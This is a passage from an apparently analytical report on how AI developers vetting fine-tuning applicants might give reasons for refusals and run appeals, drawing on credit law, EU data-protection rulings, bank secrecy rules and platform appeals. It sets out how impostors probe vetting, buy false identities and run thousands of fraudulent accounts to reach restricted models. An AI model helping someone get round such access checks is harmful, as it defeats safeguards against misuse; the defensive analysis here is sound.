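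Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and warns that AI may make outcomes harder to explain. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so examiners can't learn from it what a bank must do when outcomes are hard to explain. Better Markets is asking for something that Regulation B already largely requires, so the disagreement is about whether anyone will check that banks comply. Such checks would matter just as much for a developer that promised reasons to its applicants.

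### How often disputes lead to corrections

The best-known evidence comes from a study that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review 2,968 of their credit reports from the three national agencies. When people found a possible error that could affect their credit score, the researchers encouraged them to dispute it, then compared their reports and scores before and after.

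About 26 percent of participants found at least one such error. About 21 percent, or roughly four in five of those who found errors, got at least one report changed after a dispute. Only 13 percent of participants saw their score change, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category, where a lender might offer them a cheaper loan. In a follow-up study published in 2015, the FTC contacted 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 of them still believed that their reports contained a mistake.

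These figures show that a sizeable minority of files contain errors that the person can spot and get corrected. They are weaker evidence about adverse-action notices, because the participants came from the general population of people with credit files, not from people whom lenders had recently refused, and they had trained help. Someone with only a letter from a bank would probably find fewer errors or give up sooner. A developer's records on applicants may also be more or less accurate than credit files. If even 5 percent of the 196 honest applicants refused under the strict line had failed because of a correctable error, about 10 firms would have been affected.

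### True reasons that lead to another refusal

An explanation that gives an accurate reason for a refusal can still give the applicant bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals under seven sets of rules. Four sets controlled access to software systems, such as who may edit a shared document. The other three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid.

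In one case, a family applying for public housing had savings above the limit and already owned a home it could live in. Either one disqualified the family. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's savings were too high but did not mention the home. If the family had reduced its savings and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval, without the applicant asking for something different. Let each of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ be a smallest set of changeable facts that, given what the applicant wants, is enough for a refusal. Let C be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is valid exactly when

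C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that C includes at least one fact from every reason. For the family, R₁ contains the assets and R₂ the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂. If every reason has a fact in common, such as the applicant's role in a project, citing that one fact is enough.

Arunkumar worked through every combination of facts that the rules allowed. In six of the seven sets, where two or more reasons applied, 95 to 100 percent of refusals had no single correct reason that gave the applicant a way to succeed. The models then explained a sample drawn from 420 refusals, producing 141,750 explanations. Where the sample was meant to test several reasons at once, five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave valid explanations 92 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 70 percent for the smallest open models. With four or more separate reasons,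 the commercial models' average fell to 84 percent.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not show whether acting on them would work. Arunkumar asked three language models to judge a sample of the explanations. They rated the reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness in 84 to 89 percent of cases, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying the valid explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated valid from invalid explanations almost perfectly. A developer reviewing its own refusal letters should therefore ask whether an applicant who followed the letter would be granted access.

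Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share of valid explanations by between 14 and 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had the most room to improve. Telling three of the small models to explain what the person should change made almost no difference. When Arunkumar gave those three a complete list of the reasons, an average of 95 percent of their explanations were valid. A developer that uses a language model to write its refusal letters should calculate the reasons first and use the model only for the wording.

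Even these results overstate the quality of the explanations, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even one it doesn't suggest. For the three small models, Arunkumar also tested the exact changes that the explanations proposed. With the prompt about what to change, these led to approval in only 17 to 21 percent of cases, although 25 to 34 percent of the explanations were valid.

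The cases were artificial, and no real applicant acted on the advice. A language model identified the facts that each explanation cited, though its verdicts matched a human check in 95 percent of a sample of 200. The method needs exact rules, so it suits criteria such as account type, region or company age better than a reviewer's doubts about an applicant's purpose. But an AI developer that applies several fixed rules can easily produce the same failure. Anthropic's programme for security testers has roughly two-week reviews and a one-week wait before each new application. On that schedule, a firm with three separate faults would get access after 11 weeks if it learned of them one at a time, but after five if it learned of all three at once.

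Arunkumar's results also cast doubt on the CFPB's advice about four reasons. Four may be enough when a score combines many small factors. But if five separate rules each bar an applicant and the notice names only four, an applicant who fixes those four will be refused again. Each of the five rules is arguably a principal reason, and lenders are not allowed to leave out a principal reason.

Some applicants cannot fix the problem. In 45 to 86 percent of the refusals with several reasons under the three benefit systems, facts that applicants could not reasonably change were enough on their own for a refusal. A notice to a firm that is too young to qualify should state when it can reapply, instead of suggesting better documents.

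### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the regulation allows the decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can also have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The right to contest the decision is closer to an appeal than anything in Regulation B.

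Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the right to an explanation. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the details secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

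Similarly, if an identity company vetting applicants sent a developer a risk score for each person, and the developer refused nearly everyone above a certain score, the identity company might owe those people an explanation. A human reviewer would probably change this by weighing the score against other evidence, but not by merely confirming it.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked. In February 2025 the court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Handing over a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

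The Austrian judgment goes further than US credit law. A US bank can give only "length of residence" as a reason, whereas a company following the judgment would have to show how length of residence affected the outcome, for instance that two more years at the same address would have led to approval. This explanation is more useful to an honest applicant, but it also reveals part of the threshold.

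Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot automatically deny access to trade secrets, as Austrian law generally did. A developer in the same position could not refuse an explanation just by claiming that its vetting was confidential, but it might persuade the authority to let it withhold the details of how it spots forged documents.

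Most applicants for fine-tuning cannot use these rights, because they are companies and the GDPR protects only the data of living people. EU rules on platform decisions also cover business users. The contract company could not demand an explanation, but its director could ask what personal data the developer or its contractor held and have a false sanctions match corrected. The director probably could not contest the refusal itself, because the decision concerned the company. A sole trader or an independent researcher has a stronger case if no human was genuinely involved in the decision and the refusal affects them seriously enough, which the two judgments do not settle.

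### A refusal rewritten to the credit standard

Suppose the contract company, here called Northgate Contracts, receives this reply:

> Thank you for your interest in fine-tuning. We have reviewed your application and cannot approve it at this time. We based this decision on our internal eligibility standards.

A US lender could not send this as its statement of reasons. If the developer had found two faults in the application, it could write instead:

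> On 20 November 2026 we refused Northgate Contracts' application of 2 November to fine-tune our model on its clients' contracts. We had two reasons, and either would have been enough. First, the company number on your form belongs to NGC Services, according to the public company register, which we checked on 12 November. Second, the client agreement you sent lets you store and read your client's contracts, but not train a model on them. You would need to resolve both points before we could approve a new application. For the first, you could send a document that links Northgate Contracts to NGC Services, or correct the number. For the second, you could send an agreement that permits training, or remove that client's contracts from your data. If you think we have misread the register or the agreement, you can reply to this message by 19 January 2027 and tell us what we got wrong. You can continue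 to use our general models.

The notice comes 18 days after the application, within the 30 days a lender would have to notify a consumer or small business of a credit decision. The two headings alone would probably count as specific reasons under Regulation B, because a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The details beneath them bring the notice closer to the European standard. Naming the register follows the example of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though a public company register is not a consumer report. The invitation to point out a mistake, which credit law does not require, amounts to an appeal only if the person who reads the reply can reverse the decision.

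Northgate can act on this notice without learning anything that would help it deceive the developer, since it already knows what its own documents contain. Giving reasons is harder when the applicant is a toxicology laboratory refused because a reviewer distrusted its purpose. Following Regulation B, the developer could write "intended users of the model" without explaining what had worried the reviewer. The laboratory would then know to send a staff list and say who would have access, but it would not know whether the reviewer had doubted a particular employee or the whole account of the project. Banks sometimes must withhold even more, since US law forbids them to tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious-activity report.

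## What attackers can learn from reasons and repeated applications

Banks keep these reports secret so that criminals do not learn that the authorities may be investigating them. An AI developer that explains a refusal runs a similar risk, because an impostor can read the reason, change whatever exposed them and try again. Refusing without a reason doesn't remove the risk, because impostors can still apply repeatedly, with changes, to find out what the vetting checks. Any impostor can use published criteria to prepare in advance, whereas a reason shows one impostor what went wrong.

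### Reasons that show what the developer can detect

An expired passport is a safe reason to disclose because the applicant can read the date and everybody expects a developer to check it. Disclosing a link to another account is riskier. Suppose the developer refuses an application because the applicant paid with the same card as a customer it had banned. If the applicant is that customer, they learn from the reason that the developer compares cards across accounts.

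Before disclosing a reason, a developer should therefore ask whether it would teach an impostor anything new about what the developer can detect. An impostor would learn little from being told of a sanctions match, since the US list is public and companies are known to check it, but could learn a lot from a reviewer's doubts about an applicant's purpose, as in the toxicology laboratory's case.

Honest applicants most need the reasons that are riskiest to disclose. They can usually notice that a passport has expired without help. But if a firm shares a bookkeeper with a banned company, and the bookkeeper paid for both accounts with one card, the firm would probably never guess why the developer refused it.

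The timing of a refusal can reveal how the application was reviewed, even if the refusal gives no reasons. A refusal that arrives within seconds probably came from an automatic check, while one that takes two weeks may mean a person read the application.

### Four levels of detail in an invented example

A developer could send a bare refusal ("not approved"), a category ("we could not verify your organisation"), one specific reason, or every reason with the evidence behind it. Suppose one of eight signals caused the refusal of an impostor's application to fine-tune a model, and the impostor considers all eight equally likely. The impostor changes one signal in each new application, which requires a usable new identity that costs $2,000.

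After a bare refusal, the impostor is equally likely to succeed on any of the next eight applications. The average is

(1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5,

which costs $9,000. If the developer gives the specific reason, the impostor needs one application and spends $2,000. A category falls in between. If the developer sorts the signals into four pairs and names the pair, the average is 1.5 applications, or $3,000. With two groups of four, it is 2.5 applications, or $5,000.

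Giving every reason makes a difference only if more than one signal is wrong, so the table adds a case with three wrong signals. In that case, the impostor keeps each change and adds another until all three signals are corrected. In the middle two rows, the developer names one wrong signal or category at a time and names the next only after the impostor has corrected it.

| What the developer discloses | One signal wrong | Three signals wrong |
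|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 4.5 applications, $9,000 | 6.75 applications, $13,500 |
| One of four categories | 1.5 applications, $3,000 | About 4.1 applications, $8,100 |
| One specific reason | 1 application, $2,000 | 3 applications, $6,000 |
| Every reason, with the evidence | 1 application, $2,000 | 1 application, $2,000 |

The evidence may help the impostor more than these figures suggest, because it explains how the developer noticed each fault and therefore which checks a replacement would have to pass.

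Naming every reason spares an honest firm repeated refusals, but it can also help an adversary probe a system's access rules, as Arunkumar acknowledges. For eligibility decisions, Arunkumar recommends naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. When the reasons are sensitive, a developer might prefer to say only that there are several. This would let an honest firm know to check everything before reapplying, without telling an impostor which problem to fix first.

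The example exaggerates the value of secrecy because an impostor can change several signals at once. Changing four at a time takes 1.5 applications on average, or $3,000. Changing all eight takes one application, or $2,000, the same as if the developer had given the reason. A new identity may also come with a new document, phone number and payment card, so some signals change together.

Keeping the reason secret still has some value if each signal is expensive to change. Suppose an identity costs $2,000 and each change costs another $1,000. An impostor who knows the reason spends $3,000, while one who changes all eight signals spends $10,000. Because the second impostor gets in without learning which signal mattered, a group that wanted ten approved identities would have to change all eight signals each time, at a total cost of $100,000 instead of $30,000.

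But even the full $9,000 would not deter the impostor in an earlier example, who values access at $50,000. With eight signals and one change at a time, refusals without reasons make probing unprofitable only if each identity costs more than about $11,000.

### What another identity costs

Most of the available prices for false identities are far below $2,000, though none is for an identity used to apply for fine-tuning. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market in accounts for people Anthropic does not serve. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents now recruit real people in lower-income countries to pass such checks. In an earlier black market, sellers offered iris scans registered with Worldcoin, a digital-identity project, for less than $30.

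At $30 an identity, the impostor in the example would spend $135 after a refusal with no reason and $30 after one with a specific reason. Withholding the reason would cost the impostor another $105, but it would also keep honest applicants from learning why they were refused. *Free tokens for sale*, from the sign-in software company Okta, describes a seller who wanted $40 for an account with an AI video service. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so this is only an asking price.

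A false company with a believable trading history costs more than the use of one person's face. With the $8,000 false company from an earlier example, the impostor would spend $36,000 on average after a refusal without reasons and $8,000 after one that gives a specific reason. Withholding reasons therefore protects a developer best when its identity checks are expensive to pass. A developer whose checks are cheap to pass would gain more from improving them than from making its refusal letters vaguer.

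Some groups open so many accounts that individual refusals barely matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Okta counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for a video service in about three years. Neither case involved fine-tuning, but anyone with thousands of accounts can learn by comparing the ones that survive with the ones that don't, even if the developer gives no reasons.

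Anthropic also found that fraudsters most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. Honest newcomers use the same routes, so they will face some of the extra checks.

More determined attackers may avoid vetting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One criminal group stole access keys from an AI vendor and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Withholding the reasons for a refusal does not stop someone who steals an approved customer's access.

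### Explanations of what would have changed the decision

Research on automated decisions suggests that some explanations reveal more than others. A counterfactual explanation, the type the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone-contract case, describes what would have led to a different result.

A counterfactual explanation describes a case close to the line between approval and refusal. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) finds that an outsider can use this closeness to build a better imitation of the decision model. But the outsider needs a collection of explanations. If a developer refuses a few hundred applicants a year, each of them learns very little about the model, unless impostors pool their refusal letters.

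Impostors and honest applicants can also draw the wrong conclusion from a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank customer who learns that working more hours would have changed the decision. The customer might assume that working even longer would be safer, but if the model is complex, the extra hours could lead to a refusal again. Such reversals make it harder for attackers to copy the model, but they also give honest applicants less reason to trust the advice.

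A developer worried about impostors might look for explanations that are true but reveal little. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that a system's creator can influence its explanations, because they depend on the exact details of the model. An honest applicant could not tell whether the developer had used this influence to protect a fraud check or to hide an unfair reason.

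These results come from models that turn a fixed set of facts into a decision, so they apply more to a developer that scores its applicants than to one whose staff read the applications.

### How banks explain a refusal without revealing a report

US banks have to explain why they refuse credit but keep suspicious-activity reports secret. If customers knew about a report, they could hide evidence or threaten the person who filed it, and banks might report less.

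Banks can meet both duties because the secrecy covers the report but not the facts that prompted it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued its *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) in September with four banking regulators. The statement says a bank can discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction, ask where money came from, and tell customers that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists, provided it doesn't reveal one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) concludes that there is no blanket ban on explaining such decisions.

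Suppose a shop applies for a loan, and the bank notices that $40,000 arrived from an unknown company and left the same day. The bank files a report and refuses the loan because it cannot verify the shop's income. It can give that reason and ask about the $40,000, but it cannot mention the report. It also cannot invent a reason, because Regulation B requires the true one.

ABA Banking Journal (2022), a trade publication, describes rules under which some banks automatically close an account after two reports. If a lender applied such a rule to a loan, it could not name the rule without revealing the reports, so it would presumably have to cite the transactions behind them.

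An AI developer would have to adapt the banks' solution. Bank customers know that their bank sees their transactions, so they learn little about its methods when it mentions one. Applicants for fine-tuning may not know that the developer compares payment cards, so mentioning a matching card would reveal the method. The developer could, for instance, explain any fault in the applicant's own documents but withhold details of how it connects accounts.

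### Bank customers who get no explanation

The duty to explain a refusal of credit does not cover closing an ordinary deposit account. FinCEN's statement permits banks to explain closures but does not require them to, so customers can lose an account and never find out why.

According to the Senate Banking Committee Minority Staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025), customers filed 8,056 complaints about improper account closures in three years, and another 3,899 about being unable to open an account. In hundreds of these complaints, customers mentioned a lack of communication or explanation. A business owner in South Carolina received seven letters closing ten accounts. The letters gave a phone number but no reason. The owner called the number, and later the branch manager did too, and both heard a recording saying the bank's decision was final.

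These are customers' own accounts, and some of the closures may have been justified. The totals also don't show how often banks close accounts by mistake. Banks do not track that, according to *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (2023), and generally will not say how many accounts they close this way. They filed more than 1.8 million suspicious-activity reports in 2022, 50 percent more than two years earlier, and several reports about one customer often lead to a closure. Employees review the automatic alerts, but they are less likely to catch a mistake if nobody asks the customer.

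Customers who are given no reason tend to guess one. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* describes how the conservative commentator Michael Knowles had trouble receiving payments and blamed hostility to conservative opinions, then reported a day later that the cause was a government administrative error. An applicant refused by an AI developer that sells a competing product could similarly suspect favouritism, rightly or wrongly.

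The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to repeal the secrecy rules so that banks can tell customers why they closed an account. Repeal may be unnecessary, because banks could discuss the underlying transactions even before FinCEN's statement, which did not change the law. Much of their silence probably came from caution about hinting at a report and from the work of writing individual explanations for large numbers of alerts. A developer might stay silent for the same reasons, even if no law required it to.

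According to one complaint to the CFPB, a Discover Bank customer deposited a cheque from an employer and moved the money to another bank. After Discover locked the account, an employee told the customer that such a transfer could trigger fraud detection, and that there was no way to appeal. That information could have helped a criminal avoid detection next time, but without an appeal it was no use to the honest customer.

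### Limits on reapplication and on identities

Developers can slow probing by limiting how often people apply. Anthropic's programme for security testers, which doesn't cover fine-tuning, makes refused applicants wait seven days. With that wait and a two-week review, an impostor who uses one identity and changes one signal at a time would need 13.5 weeks on average to get past a refusal that gives no reasons. But an impostor with eight identities could send eight applications at once, each with a different change, and learn which change works in two weeks for $16,000. The wait therefore works only if the developer can recognise that the same person is behind several applications.

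A waiting period before reapplying also delays a firm that uploaded the wrong file. The developer could avoid this by letting applicants replace faulty documents during a review and applying the waiting period only after a decision on the merits.

A cap on the number of attempts can hurt honest applicants more than impostors. Suppose a developer refuses applicants without giving reasons and allows three further applications. An honest firm with a fault in one of the eight signals, but no idea which, has a 3 in 8 chance of fixing it if it changes one signal per application. An impostor has the same chance, but can buy another identity and start again. If the developer named which of the four categories contained the fault, the firm would succeed by the second of these applications.

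Limits on repeated applications need a way to tell applicants apart. OpenAI, for example, lets each person verify only one account or organisation. An impostor must therefore find another real person rather than another email address, although the agents Qian describes supply real people. The rule also restricts honest applicants. A consultant who has verified one client's organisation apparently cannot verify a second client's, and an employee who changes jobs may have trouble verifying the new employer.

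Okta recommends passkeys, which tie an account to a device or security key, as a defense against automated sign-ups. It has not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. Okta sells this technology, and it accepts that passkeys will not stop a determined person from opening an account by hand. Passkeys would do little against the impostor in the example, who applies only a handful of times.

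### Partial and private disclosure

Giving reasons by category delays an honest firm relatively little if the categories are narrow. If each category covers two signals, the firm needs 1.5 applications on average instead of one, which adds about ten days at three weeks for each review and wait. The protection is also modest, since the impostor in the example spends $3,000 instead of $2,000. Broader categories give more protection but tell applicants less about why they were refused.

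A category can also be too broad to help anyone. *Bank under no obligation to give reason for closing account* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a customer whose bank closed his accounts after an anti-money-laundering review. The bank told him about the review but not what it had found, so he did not know which payment to explain. The bank's terms did not oblige it to give any reason, and he withdrew his complaint.

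A developer could give full details for a fault like an expired passport, but only a category for a link between accounts. Anthropic did something similar when it described the campaigns against Claude. It told the public that shared payment methods and coordinated timing were among the clues, but shared technical indicators only with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Once a developer has announced that it looks at payment methods, it loses little by telling a refused firm that the firm's payment method was the problem. The firm with the shared bookkeeper could then work out what had happened.

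Developers could also give a fuller explanation to applicants who prove more about who they are. A director might appear on a video call with a passport and a company-register extract, and then receive the specific reason. An impostor would have to find someone willing to appear for each reason they wanted to learn, and the developer would know whom it had told. But stronger identification shuts out some honest people. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines identity checks for US government services and finds that live facial checks, which help to stop faked selfies, are impossible for some blind people to complete alone. An applicant refused because a facial check failed would face the same obstacle when asking why. The developer would therefore need to offer another way to prove identity, such as a notary or a meeting in person.

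The most protective option is to show the full reasons only to an independent reviewer, who could check whether the evidence supported the refusal and reverse it if not. An impostor would learn only the outcome. The developer would have to pay the reviewer and trust them with its detection methods, and the applicant would wait longer.

The applicant would also have to rely on a reviewer who may lack a crucial fact. If the reviewer saw that the firm and the banned company had used the same card, they might reasonably uphold the refusal, because only the firm could explain the bookkeeper's role. A gist, meaning a summary detailed enough for the firm to answer, would solve this but disclose more. The reviewer could instead ask the firm who pays for its accounts, much as a bank can ask where a customer's money came from. If the reviewer put the same question to every applicant who appealed, an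 impostor would learn little from it.

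## Appeals in content moderation

Social media companies handle far more appeals than any AI developer's vetting programme, and EU law lets users take some of those disputes to reviewers outside the company. The disputes are about posts and accounts rather than fine-tuning, but platforms face a similar problem to AI developers because they have to explain decisions to honest users while spammers look for ways round the rules. Lawmakers have also had to decide who pays for an appeal and whether the company must comply with the result.

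### A disputed removal, step by step

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude through a route set up by the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires.

The appeal route starts with a statement of reasons. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a company that stores users' content to explain any removal, account suspension or similar restriction by the time it takes effect. The company must name the law or rule it relied on, explain why the content breaks it, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and tell the user how to contest the decision. "Adult nudity" would not have been enough for the photographer, because Meta had to explain why a blurred picture still broke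 the rule. US credit law requires less explanation from lenders.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, online and for free. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so software alone cannot reject one. The Act does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision.

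Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an outside body, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years at a time. A body must be financially independent of platforms and users, and may not link its members' pay to case outcomes. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses has to cover the platform's costs only if the body finds that the user clearly acted in bad faith.

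| Step | Time limit for the decision | Cost to the user | Binding on the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | When the restriction takes effect | None | Not applicable |
| Internal complaint | "Without undue delay", no fixed number of days | None | Yes, as the platform's own decision |
| Outside dispute body | 90 days, up to 180 in highly complex cases | None or a nominal fee | No |

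Eder and De Gregorio (2024) point out in *A New Animal Joins the Circus* that platforms must cooperate with the outside dispute bodies in good faith, even though the bodies' decisions do not bind them. Users can also go to court at any stage, but the photographer did not need to. The dispute body disagreed with Meta and recommended showing the picture only to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026, about three months after the photographer asked for a review.

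### Spam and unfounded complaints

The Act doesn't require a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertisements spread through bots or fake accounts, because explaining each decision would reveal a platform's detection methods to the people most likely to exploit them. Few spammers will probably want to use the right they still have to go to court.

The exception depends on the platform's own classification, so an honest shop whose advertisements resemble spam may get no explanation and no notice of how to complain. An AI developer that copied the rule could limit this harm by requiring evidence of both deception and volume. The exception would then cover forty nearly identical applications from companies that share a bank account, but not a single application with a worrying purpose, like the toxicology laboratory's.

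Under Article 23, platforms must stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where they can tell, the person's intent. A complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see it without any real analysis, so someone who loses several arguable complaints has not misused the system.

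For vetting, this rule would be fairer than a fixed cap on appeals. A firm that appealed twice with new documents would keep its right to appeal, while one that sent the same empty form 30 times would lose it for a while. But the rule would do more to save staff time than to keep impostors out, because a capable impostor can write a plausible complaint and can return under another identity after a suspension.

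The Act also lets a platform refuse to deal with a certified outside body if another has already resolved a dispute about the same content and grounds. Otherwise a user could try one body after another until one agreed with them. A developer that offered an outside appeal would need the same limit.

### A year of outside appeals

The photographer's case went to Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information to process. It issued about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

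| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe can issue a default decision when a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, in which case nobody outside the platform has checked whether its original decision was right. Users won 88 percent of all decisions if defaults count as wins, but only 59 percent of those in which the Centre saw the content. The Centre's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) found that more than three-quarters of decisions went against platforms. That figure probably included defaults, so the fall to 59 percent is not evidence that platforms have improved.

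The Centre disagreed with 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave reported content up. It disagreed with 35 percent of account suspensions, which resemble vetting more closely because they determine who may use a service. That figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 suspension cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content and sometimes sent only the text from the user's profile.

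Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, calls the right to outside review revolutionary. Hughes is the Centre's chief executive and so has an interest in its success. For suspended users, the right has usually produced a default decision that the platform can ignore. The Centre does not get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups and ruled against the platforms in about two-thirds of them, but it knew of only a handful of decisions that the platforms had carried out.

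An outside appeal over fine-tuning would fail in the same way if the developer could withhold its file. The developer would have to commit in advance to showing the reviewer the application, the evidence and the reasons for the refusal. If it missed the deadline, the penalty could be a fresh review by someone who had no part in the first decision. A binding ruling for the applicant by default would be too dangerous, since a lost file could get an impostor approved.

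### Reversal rates and error rates

The Centre's 59 percent does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 appeal and 20 win. The reversal rate is 40 percent, but the appeals have shown only 2 percent of the refusals to be wrong. If the reviewers judged all 50 appeals correctly, the share of refusals that were mistaken is

(20 + u) / 1,000,

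where u is the number of mistakes among the 950 refusals that nobody appealed. If u is zero, the error rate is 2 percent. If one in ten of the 950 was a mistake, u is 95 and the error rate is 11.5 percent. The appeals alone cannot tell the developer which is closer to the truth.

The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose the developer starts sending better refusal letters, and 25 applicants with hopeless cases decide not to appeal. The same 20 applicants now win out of 25 appeals instead of 50, so the reversal rate doubles to 80 percent although the first decisions are no worse. At the Centre, about half of the reviewed cases were complaints about hate speech that platforms had left up. Many came from campaign groups that had picked out posts they thought broke the rules, so one would expect a high reversal rate. The reversal rate can also be much higher than the share of all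 decisions that are reversed. Anthropic reversed about one account ban for every ten appeals, but only about 0.4 percent of all bans.

An appeal can also succeed when the original refusal was reasonable, for example because the firm has now sent a missing client agreement. A developer should count these reversals separately because they call for clearer instructions to applicants, while reversals of refusals based on a misread document call for better reviewing.

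To estimate its error rate, the developer could pick 100 of the 950 unappealed refusals at random, mix them with approved applications and have reviewers judge them all without knowing the original decisions. If the reviewers approved 8 of the 100, the developer could estimate that about 76 of the 950 refusals were mistakes. Adding the 20 reversals gives an error rate of roughly 10 percent. The audit would also find applicants who had a good case but never appealed, whom the developer could invite back.

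The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many internal complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and the median time they take to decide complaints. It would be easy to require the same of developers, but judging the quality of vetting from these figures would also require a random audit.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also submits some disputes to the Oversight Board, a group that includes academics, journalists and civil society figures. Users normally have to finish Meta's own appeal process first. The Board selects a few cases, usually difficult ones that affect many other users, and Meta can also refer cases to it. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether to remove or restore content, unless doing so could break the law. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, the Board's recommendations for changing the rules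 are not binding.

A user's appeal is very unlikely to be heard. In 2022 the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals and issued 12 decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in nine of the 12, but because the cases were hand-picked, that 75 percent rate is almost no guide to Meta's ordinary decisions. In 2023 the Board issued more than 50 decisions, partly by using a shorter format for cases in which Meta had already admitted a mistake. Counting those cases as reversals raises the overturn rate. The Board normally aims to decide a full case within 90 days.

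Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money already in the trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling. However, the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta will decide whether to provide it. Meta also chose the Board's first co-chairs, who then helped select the other members.

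The Board's influence comes mostly from its recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 since January 2021 and reports implementation or progress on 74 percent of them. This figure is more credible than a company's own count because the Board asks Meta for proof of implementation, though "progress" can fall well short of completion. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own count, which is that it had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, though responses can include refusals.

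A similar board could help fine-tuning applicants whose cases it never heard. If it found that a developer's rule on professional references unfairly excluded independent consultants, the developer could change the rule for all of them. The board would be a poor way to correct individual refusals, since most applicants would never reach it. According to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, the Oversight Board plans to look more closely at the deployment of AI tools and products, but that is a different task from hearing customers' appeals.

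### How users respond to explanations and appeals

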